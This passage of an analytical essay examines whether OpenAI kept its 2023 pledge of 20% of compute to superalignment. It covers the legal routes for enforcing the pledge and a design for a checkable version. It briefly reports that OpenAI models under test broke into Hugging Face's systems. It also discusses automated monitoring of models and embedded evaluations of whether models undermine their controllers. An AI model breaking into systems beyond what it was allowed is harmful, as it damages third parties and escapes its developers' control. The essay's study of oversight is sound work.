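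The timing also gave OpenAI a reason to prefer this reading. It had disbanded the Superalignment team in May, so it could not claim to be keeping a promise to give that team compute. It could have cited its own announcement to tell the senators that the 20% was for superintelligence alignment, whichever team did the work. But they might then have asked who was doing that work now that the only team OpenAI had named for it was gone.

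Some critics also misdescribed the pledge. TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* reported that a note attached to Altman's post described the 20% as specifically for the group whose leaders had left. The note was right that Altman had changed the promise, but OpenAI had not reserved the compute for one team.

### The best case for OpenAI

OpenAI's defenders can cite the 2023 announcement, which said the company expected "many teams to contribute" to solving the problem, from inventing methods to deploying them. Deployment would put some of this work close to the company's products. A product team that used a new oversight method on the latest version of ChatGPT could reasonably count some of that compute toward the pledge.

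Altman and Brockman's joint post suggests a broader argument. They wrote that there was no proven playbook for reaching AGI safely and that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". If people learn how to align very capable systems mainly by aligning each new model as it arrives, safety work on current models can't be clearly separated from work on superintelligence. Leike accepted part of this, since he wanted to test his team's methods on GPT-5. On this view, Kwon's phrase "AI safety" fairly describes how OpenAI expected to solve the original problem.

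OpenAI had rejected much of this argument in 2023, when it announced the new team because it believed that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". If making ChatGPT safer with existing techniques had been enough, OpenAI would have had little need for the pledge. It could have changed its mind after a year of research, which would be a respectable reason for using the compute differently. But then it should have said that its plans had changed, and Kwon instead said that this had always been the intention.

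The lack of a schedule gives OpenAI a stronger defence. Only about one of the four years had passed when Kwon wrote his letter, so OpenAI could have supplied very little compute and still planned to provide the rest by July 2027. His statement that it continued to uphold the commitment may therefore have been literally true. The reported 1% to 2% does not contradict it, because that share roughly fits a schedule with most of the compute in the fourth year.

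The defence is much weaker if OpenAI owed a steady fifth from the start. By the estimates given earlier, the Superalignment team received 5% to 10% of what was due on that schedule. For OpenAI to have kept the pledge, other teams would have had to use the remaining 90% to 95% on work that counted towards it. That is possible if "safety" includes things like running filters on ChatGPT's enormous traffic, but it is hard to believe if only research on superintelligence alignment counts, because OpenAI had called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem.

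### Stein-Perlman's criticism and correction

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, called Kwon's statement "straightforward gaslighting". He pointed to the announcement's opening lines, where OpenAI introduced the team and the compute in the same sentence. He wrote that, as far as he knew, everyone, including people at OpenAI and close to it, had understood the compute to be for Superalignment. He acknowledged that he had not found a fully explicit statement saying so from OpenAI or its leaders.

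How people understood the pledge is useful evidence, especially if OpenAI's staff understood it this way and their managers did not correct them. But Leike had suggested otherwise in a public interview a year earlier, so the accusation went too far.

In a later clarification, Stein-Perlman quoted the sentence about "many teams" and accepted that OpenAI had pledged the compute to superintelligence alignment, not to the Superalignment team. He still thought that some work should not count toward the pledge, such as that of the post-training team, which turns a newly trained model into a usable product, and the more immediate projects of the groups that work on the safety of released models and on testing for dangerous capabilities.

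The clarification strengthened his case, because he no longer had to show that OpenAI had promised the compute to one team, a claim the 2023 text does not support. Kwon had rebutted only that claim and had not explained why a promise about superintelligence should now cover every kind of safety.

Stein-Perlman also conceded that, read literally, the commitment might not require OpenAI to give safety any compute until 2027. He argued that OpenAI had still violated the spirit of the commitment by refusing the team compute and giving it no plan for when the compute would arrive. This criticism is fair even on the reading most favourable to OpenAI, because if the company meant to supply most of the compute in the fourth year, it could have told its researchers so in the first. Kahn's source said that nobody told them this.

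He added that demand for chips from other safety work was not the reason the team had missed out. If true, this would seriously weaken the company-wide defence, but OpenAI has published no figures that could confirm or refute his claim.

He also complained about the amount, calling Kwon's sentence "close to the maximally misleading way" to say that the pledge covered only the compute secured by July 2023 and that OpenAI had until 2027 to use it. This is harsh, because Kwon did include the words "we had secured". But the senators had shown in their question that they misunderstood what the 20% was a share of, and Kwon could have corrected them in one more sentence.

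### Whether the reorganisation could have helped

OpenAI moved the Superalignment team's researchers into its wider research organisation. Several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team from OpenAI's other researchers might have been a mistake all along, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". The people training new models may come to see safety as another group's job, or as an obstacle.

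Integration could also have eased the compute shortage. Alignment researchers who work alongside the people training the largest models can run some of their experiments within those projects, without requesting separate compute. They may also learn earlier what the next model will be able to do. Leike had expected to hand some methods over to other teams to scale up, which is easier if the groups already work together.

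But the change could equally have left alignment with less compute. A separate team has a budget that its leaders can defend, and its members can see when managers cut it. Once the researchers are spread across other groups, their experiments compete with each group's main project, and nobody may be responsible for tracking the total. The Superalignment team had fared badly in negotiations over compute even with two senior leaders, so its former members could not expect to do better without them.

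The Information gave other reasons for scepticism. The new structure appeared to give more power directly to Altman, and the Safety and Security Committee consisted of Altman and three other directors, half of the eight-member board it was supposed to advise.

The experts' argument was about how to organise researchers, and it does not excuse the earlier compute shortage. OpenAI had run the team as a separate group for ten months. If it thought integration was a better way to use the promised compute, it could have moved the compute with the people and said so.

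### No later accounting

OpenAI does not appear to have published any accounting of the pledge since August 2024. It has not said how much compute the promised 20% amounted to, how much of it has been used, or which teams used it.

When the New Yorker returned to the subject in April 2026, OpenAI disputed the claim about better hardware but is not known to have given any figures. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI and Altman "continue to attempt to memory hole" the promise, meaning that they wanted people to forget it. That is too strong for 2024, when Kwon and Altman both publicly restated the pledge. It fits the following two years better, though outsiders could not distinguish such an attempt from ordinary reluctance to reopen an embarrassing subject.

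If OpenAI was saving most of the compute for the fourth year, which began in July 2026, the alignment work should now be using far more of it than before. OpenAI has not announced any such increase.

### The 20% of August 2026

A figure of about 20% that OpenAI published in 2026 measures compute used to monitor models, not the share of its secured compute devoted to alignment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, describes new safeguards for its most capable models. The company introduced them after models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting company, and after early results suggested that another model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. The safeguards include automated monitoring, which OpenAI estimated to require compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference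 compute being monitored".

Inference means running a model rather than training it. If OpenAI uses 100 chip-hours to run a model under this monitoring, the monitoring uses about 20 more, or a sixth of the combined 120. The percentage varies considerably with the type of work, and OpenAI did not publish how much inference it monitors, so nobody outside the company can work out what share of its total compute goes to monitoring.

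The 2023 pledge was for a fifth of all the compute OpenAI had secured by a certain date, whatever its use. The monitoring figure is a percentage of only the compute used for the work being monitored, so the amount it represents rises and falls with that work. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) also described the figure as an addition to the compute used for the monitored work, and reported that OpenAI would not bill customers for it.

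The pledge and the monitoring also have different purposes. The pledged compute was for research on a problem OpenAI did not know how to solve, whereas the monitoring is meant to catch dangerous behaviour by models it is already building and using. The monitoring figure is also an estimate of how much compute the task requires, not a commitment. OpenAI would gladly reduce it to 10% if a more efficient system worked just as well, but halving the compute for alignment research would break the pledge.

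It is less clear whether monitoring could count towards the promise as Kwon and Altman restated it. Altman's phrase "safety efforts across the entire company" seems to include it. But Kwon introduced the pledge as a way to further OpenAI's "safety research agenda", and routine monitoring is not research, though developing a better monitor would be.

By a rough calculation, OpenAI could be supplying the whole of the promised fifth, under Altman's wording, by monitoring about one-twentieth of its own computing, without doing any research on superintelligence. A fifth of its capacity at the end of 2023 was about 40 megawatts. If capacity was tripling over the course of 2026, as Epoch AI infers, it had reached about 3.8 gigawatts by the time of the August post. If monitoring uses 20% as much power as the models it covers, it would use 40 megawatts to cover models drawing 200 megawatts, which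 is about 5% of the total. Monitoring at this rate would not make up for earlier years if the company owed a steady fifth from the start. But if it owed only a quarter of that over the four years, as under the schedule of "5% a year", monitoring at this rate until July 2027 would cover almost 90% of the pledge.

OpenAI did not make this argument, and it did not mention the 2023 pledge in the post. It wrote that it was continuing "to invest aggressively in alignment research", but did not specify an amount. It did seem willing to give up something for safety. According to the post, it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It was also moving safety and alignment work to its newly secured systems ahead of other research. That gives alignment researchers priority, but it doesn't show how much compute they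 have.

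## Why nobody could make OpenAI keep the promise

OpenAI made the pledge in a post on its website, and nobody has produced a contract that repeats it. Staff, customers, investors, directors, state officials and senators all had some influence over the company, but probably none of them could have won a court order requiring it to provide the compute.

### Staff who joined or stayed

Researchers who took or kept a job at OpenAI because of the pledge had the best claim. US courts can enforce a promise without a contract under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (2d) 90 Promise Reasonably Inducing Action or Forbearance* gives a standard version of the rule, under which a promise binds if the person who made it should have expected others to act on it, they did act on it, and "injustice can be avoided only by enforcement of the promise". Judges may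 limit the remedy.

In *Moncada v. West Coast Quartz Corp* (2013), the California Court of Appeal applied the doctrine to three employees in a similar position. The owners of their company wanted key staff to stay until they sold it, so they promised bonuses large enough to retire on. The three stayed for five years, and one turned down nine job offers. The owners then sold the company for about $30 million and paid no bonuses. A lower court threw out the employees' suit, but the appeal judges, who had to assume the employees' account was true, held that they had a valid claim. The judges found "enough to retire" definite enough to enforce, because a financial planner could calculate a sum from each person's debts, lifestyle and life expectancy.

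The judges contrasted this with two 1993 cases in which the promises had been too vague to enforce. In *Ladas v. California State Automobile Association*, an employer had promised to consider competitors' pay when it set commissions, and the court found "no rational method for determining breach or computing damages". In *Rochlis v. Walt Disney*, an employee said the company had promised him meaningful participation in creative decisions. Enforcing that promise would have drawn the court into the daily running of the business.

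OpenAI's pledge falls between these cases. "20%" is more precise than "enough to retire", and a court could order OpenAI to disclose how much compute it had secured by July 2023. But a judge would also have to decide which work counted as alignment and how much compute OpenAI had to provide by each date, and the possible schedules differ by a factor of four. OpenAI would argue that ruling on these points would require the judge to divide its chips between teams, which is close to what the *Rochlis* court refused to do.

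Even a researcher who won a lawsuit would probably receive money rather than compute, and perhaps very little of it. In *Toscano v. Greene Music, 124 Cal. App. 4th 685 (2004)*, a man gave up one job for another that never materialised, and the court measured his future losses by the wages he would have earned in the old job, not the promised one (Oncidi, 2005). A researcher who left a university for OpenAI probably earned more there, so by this measure the loss would be zero. The team's members lost the chance to run certain experiments, which is very hard to price.

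OpenAI could also have quoted Leike, who said publicly in 2023 that the compute was not necessarily for his team. His later remark that the plan was an effective retention tool would have helped the other side, since it suggests that OpenAI could expect staff to rely on the promise. Former staff also had to consider the exit terms that put their equity at risk.

A researcher could instead have alleged promissory fraud, which means making a promise with no intention of keeping it. The researcher would have needed evidence of what OpenAI's leaders intended in July 2023. Murati's reported remark that the commitment had never been realistic would support the claim, but people can sincerely make unrealistic promises.

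California also allows only three years for a fraud suit, starting when a person learns of facts that should raise suspicion, as OpenAI (2025) pointed out in a motion in Elon Musk's lawsuit against it. The team's members knew about the refused requests by May 2024 at the latest, so their time to sue would run out by about May 2027, two months before the pledge's four years end. A researcher who waited to see whether OpenAI would supply most of the compute in the fourth year could lose the right to sue for fraud before that year ended.

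### Customers and the public

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer-protection agency. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", but a federal appeals court held in *Holloway v. Bristol-Myers* (1973) that consumers cannot sue under it themselves. Under the FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product.

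A broken promise can meet this test. The FTC's policy statement lists failing to perform promised services as an example of deception, and in 2011 the agency accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. But Facebook's promises were about a service that people were using. ChatGPT's customers were not buying alignment research, and it would be hard to show that many of them chose it over a rival because of the pledge.

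The pledge was also a promise to dedicate compute over the next four years, so it was false when OpenAI made it only if the company did not mean it. A claim about current practice, such as "We do not share your data," can be false whatever the company intends. In its motion against Musk, OpenAI cited rulings that predictions about future goals are generally not fraud, and that one defendant's claim to be "committed" to a company was too vague to support a fraud case. Those were private lawsuits, and the FTC does not have to prove an intention to deceive, but it would still have to identify something misleading in the announcement.

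OpenAI's 2024 statements were legally riskier because they described the present, as when Kwon told the senators that OpenAI continued to uphold the pledge. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let a consumer sue Nike over its statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, some of which it had made in letters to universities. California voters narrowed this route in 2004 with Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. A plaintiff would also have had to prove that Kwon's statement was false, which was very difficult because the pledge had no schedule and OpenAI published no figures.

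The FTC could have demanded the figures, since it can order companies to hand over documents. The Washington Post reported in July 2023 that the agency was already using this power in an investigation of OpenAI, but the investigation focused on data security and on false statements ChatGPT had made about people.

### Investors

Securities fraud law applies to private companies, which OpenAI was when it made the pledge. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 prohibits material false statements in connection with the purchase or sale of any security. An investor who sued over the pledge would have faced the same difficulty about future intentions. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the investor would also have had to show that the statement caused a financial loss.

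OpenAI's investors probably gained from the shortage, because chips that served ChatGPT's users brought in revenue and chips used for alignment research did not. Microsoft put $13 billion into the company between 2019 and 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Altman testified that Microsoft could commercialise AGI only to the extent that OpenAI did, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Microsoft therefore had little reason to complain that too much compute was going to products.

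Private and public companies differ more in what they must disclose. OpenAI filed no annual or quarterly reports in 2023, and the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone is not enough for a claim of misleading statements under Rule 10b-5. A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company and its directors if the statement contains a material falsehood or omits a required fact, without proving intent to deceive. If OpenAI had repeated the pledge in a registration statement, its lawyers would have wanted to know what "secured" meant and who was tracking the compute.

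Listed companies also have a legal protection that private ones lack. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects their forward-looking statements, including management's plans, if they add meaningful warnings. It covers companies that already file reports, but not initial public offerings. A listed company could therefore make the same pledge, warn that its need for compute might change, and be fairly safe from securities lawsuits. In May 2026 OpenAI was considering a public offering at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, Bloomberg Government reported. Investors may eventually get fuller disclosure, but only years after the Superalignment team was disbanded.

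### The charity's board and the attorneys general

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had the most direct power to enforce the pledge. They could have asked to see the compute budgets, told management to meet the 20%, or replaced the chief executive. They fired Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour with them, not about compute, and the staff revolt reversed the decision within days. After that, only an unusually determined board would have confronted him about one team's share of compute.

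A court would probably not fault directors who let management decide how much compute went to alignment. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's courts presume that directors are informed and act in good faith when they make business decisions, as the state's Supreme Court explained in *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984). Dividing chips between research and products is an ordinary business decision. Jeremy Kolter, an AI safety researcher who joined the board in August 2024, was satisfied with the company's priorities. He testified that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI and that, in his experience, the company had not put profit before safety. KTVU's account of his testimony includes no figure for their compute.

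State attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI's lawyer reminded the jury in the Musk trial that two of them oversee the nonprofit, which is incorporated in Delaware and works in California. Under *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles* (1953), which OpenAI cited in its motion, a California charity must use all its assets for the purposes declared in its articles of incorporation.

Such purposes are very general. OpenAI's is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and its managers can argue that selling ChatGPT serves that purpose by paying for research. An attorney general would have a plausible case if the nonprofit gave its assets away, but would struggle to prove that it had abandoned its mission by giving one team 2% of its compute instead of 20%.

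Attorneys general can also bargain. In 2025, OpenAI wanted to convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation without a legal challenge from either state. Those negotiations would have been a good time for the attorneys general to ask what had happened to the 20%.

Very few other people can sue to protect a charity's mission. Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code limits the right to the charity itself, its officers and directors, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and the attorney general or someone the attorney general authorises. OpenAI argued that the section does not apply to Delaware corporations, and that even if it did, former directors could not sue under it. If former directors cannot sue, Sutskever, who had co-led the team while on the board, lost this option when he left it.

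### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk sued OpenAI in his own name in August 2024 over a much larger promise. He said its founders had assured him it would remain a nonprofit working for humanity, and that he had donated $38 million on that understanding. OpenAI noted in its motion that California's attorney general had refused, while the case was under way, to authorise him to sue on the state's behalf.

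The judge in Musk's lawsuit, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, asked why he had put tens of millions of dollars into OpenAI without a contract. His lawyer replied that Musk's relationship with Altman had been "built on trust", Fortune (2025) reported. In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit while the case continued, because it was "a toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

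OpenAI then tried to end the case without a trial. It argued that Musk had no right to enforce the charity's purposes, that its leaders had only expressed enthusiasm for the nonprofit structure, and that he had waited too long to sue. The judge rejected the motion in January 2026 and let four claims against OpenAI proceed, including fraud (MLex, *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion*, 2026).

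Musk's complaint originally contained 26 claims. He dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving only two claims (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). These were breach of charitable trust, which means using a charity's assets against the purpose they were given for, and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. The jury therefore never considered whether the founders' assurances were fraudulent, the question closest to the one the 20% pledge raises.

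On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim. OpenAI argued that he had missed the deadline because he stopped donating directly in 2017 and it set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know about it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the limits on investors' profits. The jury's verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed both claims as "untimely", Fortune (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal.

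Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its promises, so the result does not mean that it was free to do so. The result shows how many obstacles a plaintiff faces before a court considers that question. Musk could afford years of litigation and had given the charity a large sum. A Superalignment researcher would have had a published promise to quote, which Musk lacked, but could not have claimed to be a major donor and would have had far less money for lawyers.

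The trial also produced no figure for the team's compute, despite hours of testimony from people who knew about it. Gonzalez Rogers's rulings may explain why. She repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence about AI safety, and said of a possible future case about AI harming humanity, "that is not this trial", according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

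### The senators

When five senators asked OpenAI about the pledge in 2024, the company gave them an assurance but no percentage, and they did not compel a fuller answer. Senate Rule XXVI gives committees the power to subpoena witnesses and documents, so individual senators must persuade a committee to act. Kwon also took little legal risk by leaving the percentage out of OpenAI's reply. The federal law against false statements, section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, covers statements to Congress only in limited settings, such as committee investigations, and omitting information does not necessarily make an answer false.

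### Benefits first, costs later

OpenAI benefited from the pledge almost at once. It used the announcement to invite researchers to apply, give existing staff a reason to stay, and show the public that it took the dangers of its technology seriously. To keep the pledge, it would later have to set aside chips that it also wanted for ChatGPT and for training its next models. Brockman testified that he, Altman and Musk had realised as early as 2017 that compute was the resource they most needed to grow.

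Economists call this problem time inconsistency, after a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. The best plan to announce can stop being the best one to carry out once the announcement has had its effect. The researchers had joined by the autumn of 2023, so giving them more chips would not recruit them again. From then on, a purely self-interested company would keep the promise only if breaking it would hurt the company more than giving up the chips.

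By the earlier estimates, OpenAI kept nearly $300 million worth of compute for other uses during the team's ten months by not giving it a steady fifth of its secured compute. OpenAI could expect almost no legal penalty. It risked its reputation, but outsiders could not see the budgets, and the damage began only when employees left and talked to reporters. Whatever harm that did, OpenAI was valued at about $852 billion by the time of the Musk trial.

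This could have happened without anyone at OpenAI planning to break the promise. Managers reviewed budgets every quarter, and each time they could reasonably decide that a surge of new users or an unfinished training run was more urgent than research with a 2027 deadline. A series of such decisions could leave the team with 1% or 2%.

OpenAI's defenders could fairly reply that a company in such a fast-changing market needs to be free to reassign its chips. In July 2023 nobody knew how many people would use ChatGPT a year later, or what the next model would need. The Superalignment team had nothing ready to run at scale, so a fifth of the machines might have stood idle while other researchers waited. Judges also recognise this need for flexibility, and the California Supreme Court wrote in *Scott v. Pacific Gas & Electric* (1995), as quoted by the California Court of Appeal, that courts will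 not enforce vague promises that provide no standards for limiting "an employer's inherent authority to manage its enterprise".

This is a good argument for changing the pledge, but not for changing it silently. OpenAI could have announced in early 2024 that the team could not yet use a fifth of the compute, and given a lower figure and a date for reviewing it. That would have been embarrassing, and some researchers might have left. But a voluntary promise is believable largely because going back on it would be embarrassing, so a company that can avoid the embarrassment by saying nothing gives up very little by promising.

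OpenAI had openly revised a larger commitment before. In 2022 it amended its certificate of incorporation to remove its open-source mission, and it explained at the trial that it had not wanted to speed up its competitors' progress, KTVU reported. Delaware corporations must file such amendments with the state, and anyone can obtain a copy. OpenAI could reduce the compute for alignment without such a filing, just by approving another quarterly budget.

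## What would make a pledge of computing power checkable

OpenAI could cut the compute for alignment without telling anyone because it had never said how much it had committed for any given year. An outsider could check such a pledge only if the pledge set an amount for each year and someone independent could compare that amount with the company's records.

### The 2023 pledge, rewritten

The version of the pledge below keeps OpenAI's 20% share, July 2023 base and four-year period. It assumes a base of 100,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI was running at the end of 2023. An H100-year is the work one H100 chip does running continuously for a year.

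| Part | How the pledge could have read |
|---|---|
| Base | All AI chips that OpenAI owned, rented or had on firm order on 5 July 2023, equal to 100,000 H100s |
| Unit | H100-years, with a published conversion rate for each type of chip |
| Yearly schedule | 5,000 H100-years in the first year, then 15,000, 25,000 and 35,000 |
| Qualifying work | Research by any team on aligning or overseeing AI much more capable than people; running, monitoring and improving products does not count |
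| Budget holder | The heads of the Superalignment team; if they leave, the board names a successor within 30 days |
| Reports | Every quarter to the board and every year to the public |
| Outside checker | An auditor who can read the usage logs and publish a conclusion |
| Consequence | OpenAI makes up a shortfall within a year or pays its rental value to outside alignment researchers |

The four yearly amounts add up to 80,000 H100-years, the same total as a fifth of the base each year. They start low because the team had nothing ready to run at scale in 2023. A pledge of a quarter as much would also have been checkable, as long as the researchers and the public knew the figure in advance.

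The base for the 20% includes rented chips because OpenAI reportedly rents most of its hardware. Epoch AI likewise counts the compute a developer uses rather than the compute it owns.

Measuring compute in H100-equivalents only partly accounts for chip quality, because many old chips can count as thousands of H100s and still be unable to train one big model together. The team's largest autoencoder ran in 512 parts that had to exchange data constantly. A careful pledge would therefore also include a block of up-to-date, connected chips, perhaps 2,000 of them for three months a year.

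The budget holder must be able to use the year's compute without asking the people training the next model. According to people close to the team, Leike had to argue for compute every quarter.

The last part of the pledge would need a contract with an outside body, such as a research fund that agreed to do something in return, because the 2023 announcement gave few people a legal claim. California courts generally uphold a contract that fixes damages in advance if the amount was reasonable when the parties signed. At $2 an hour, the 2024 price used earlier, an H100-year costs about $17,500, which is a reasonable measure of what the researchers would have lost.

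### What the first annual report would have had to state

The first report would have covered July 2023 to June 2024. The right-hand column shows how much of it an outsider can fill in today.

| Line of the report | What outsiders know |
|---|---|
| Chips running and on order on 5 July 2023 | Estimates only |
| Compute due in the first year | 5,000 H100-years, under the rewritten pledge |
| Compute supplied to the Superalignment team | About 850 to 1,700 H100-years, if the team had 1% to 2% of the total |
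| Compute supplied to other teams for qualifying work, with a list of projects | Nothing |
| Types of chip supplied | Mostly the oldest cluster, according to one researcher |
| Requests refused while the year's total was below target, with reasons | Managers routinely refused requests, according to Kahn's sources; nobody has published a count |
| Budget holder at the end of the year | Unknown after May 2024 |

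Unless other teams did a lot of qualifying work, OpenAI would have had to report a shortfall of 3,300 to 4,150 H100-years, which would have cost roughly $58 million to $73 million to rent. OpenAI spent billions on compute in 2024, so it could have afforded the penalty, but it would have had to explain the shortfall.

The report would have been due in July 2024, when five senators asked OpenAI whether it was keeping the promise. OpenAI could have answered by sending them a copy. The board would have known much sooner, from its first quarterly report in the autumn of 2023.

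### What existing laws and codes require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) deals with compute more directly than any other existing instrument. Companies, including OpenAI, have signed it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 8.2 of its safety and security chapter requires management to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people responsible for large-scale risks. Those resources include computing power, staff, money and information.

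The European Commission backs the code and can demand documents and fine companies under the AI Act. But the code doesn't set a percentage, so a company could call either 1% or 20% of its compute "appropriate", and the Commission would have to show that the company's managers had judged badly. The measure also concerns the risks of a company's own models, so it may not cover research on aligning systems that nobody has built yet.

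California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The framework does not have to include any figure for safety spending.

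The law could still help a company that wanted to make its pledge credible. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its models under both the California law and the AI Act. If OpenAI put the rewritten pledge into that document, it could no longer drop the pledge silently. OpenAI would also break the law if it made a materially false statement about its compliance, unless it had made the statement reasonably and in good faith. Employees who manage serious safety risks could report a violation to California's attorney general, and OpenAI could not use a contract to stop them.

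Only the attorney general can sue under the law, for at most $1 million per violation. A fine of that size would hardly affect a decision about hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of compute, so the law's main effect would come from the disclosure.

*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on compute for training and research in 2024 would be about $1.7 billion, compared with about $360 million a year for the pledged fifth of its 2023 machines. The proposed amount would also grow with the company's research budget. But the proposal was an appeal in a scientific journal, with no one to check compliance and no penalty for falling short, and "ethical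 use" covers far more than alignment.

No other leading developer is known to have pledged a share of its compute to alignment. On 21 May 2024, the day Kahn's article appeared, OpenAI and 15 other companies promised at a summit in Seoul to assign "sufficient resources" to their safety commitments, without giving an amount. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with philanthropic donors, had announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. The fund is far smaller than the 20% pledge, but it is easier to check because the money leaves the companies and the recipients can confirm that it arrived.

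### How companies kept their White House commitments

In July 2023, the same month as OpenAI's pledge, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Nine more companies signed later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that all 16 had kept these commitments.

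The four researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own published documents up to the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters, and all four discussed the rest. A zero meant they had found no adequate public evidence, so a company could keep a commitment and still score zero.

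The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

One of OpenAI's five failures was in empowering its trust and safety teams. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed, and Wang and colleagues cite their teams' powers and role in product launches, not their budgets. These teams mostly deal with misuse, so the result is weak evidence about alignment research, but it shows how rarely companies publish what a safety team receives.

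OpenAI passed the indicator on advancing AI safety research. This is compatible with everything Kahn's sources said about the compute shortage, because a company can publish good research while giving its researchers far less compute than it promised. Wang and colleagues also excluded leaks and press reports to be fair to the companies, so accounts of the shortage could not have lowered OpenAI's score. Companies score better in this kind of study when they disclose more, but the study cannot detect a shortfall in a budget that a company never published.

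Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also suggested that companies report their progress, for example after six months. OpenAI's pledge gave a percentage, which made it more precise than most of the White House commitments, but it did not specify what evidence would show the pledge had been kept or include a plan to report progress.

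### OpenAI's figures on its own GPUs

OpenAI has since published data similar to what a report on the pledge would need. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) includes figures on how the company moved GPUs between classes of model in August, after it restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible hacking ability. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

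OpenAI did not give the number of GPUs, but these percentages are enough to calculate shares. Suppose Astra-class models started with 100 GPUs. They would have lost about 59, and the others would have gained 85% of that, or about 50. Since that was a 17.2% increase, the others must have started with about 290. The Astra class therefore fell from roughly 25% of the total to 11% in a week.

The figures cover only one kind of training, reinforcement learning, and only the work that OpenAI chose to analyse. Nobody outside the company has checked them. Still, they show that OpenAI can track its allocations from week to week and publish percentages without revealing how many chips it has.

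OpenAI also sorted some of this compute by purpose. It reported that between 20 July and 6 August, most of the GPU allocation for Astra-class experiments went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. A report on the 20% would require the same kind of sorting, along with a definition of qualifying work. Tests of a more secure research environment, for example, would count as "safety efforts", Altman's phrase from 2024, but probably not as research on aligning superintelligence.

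The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* pointed out that the compute had been redirected rather than shut off. OpenAI similarly concluded that researchers will find other uses for chips they can no longer use on a restricted model. A pledge could therefore give whoever holds the alignment budget first claim on chips that a safety restriction frees up.

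OpenAI argued in the same post that AI companies should have to publish their progress towards AI that improves itself. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies' safety frameworks to become mandatory and be enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. If companies had to report how fast they were automating research, also reporting how much compute went to alignment would add little work.

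### Outside assessors and auditors

In September 2026, Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements for four organisations to work inside the company. None of the announced assignments covers how much compute or money safety work receives.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, has the broadest assignment. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the people controlling them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. The evaluator METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the interpretability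 company Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models.

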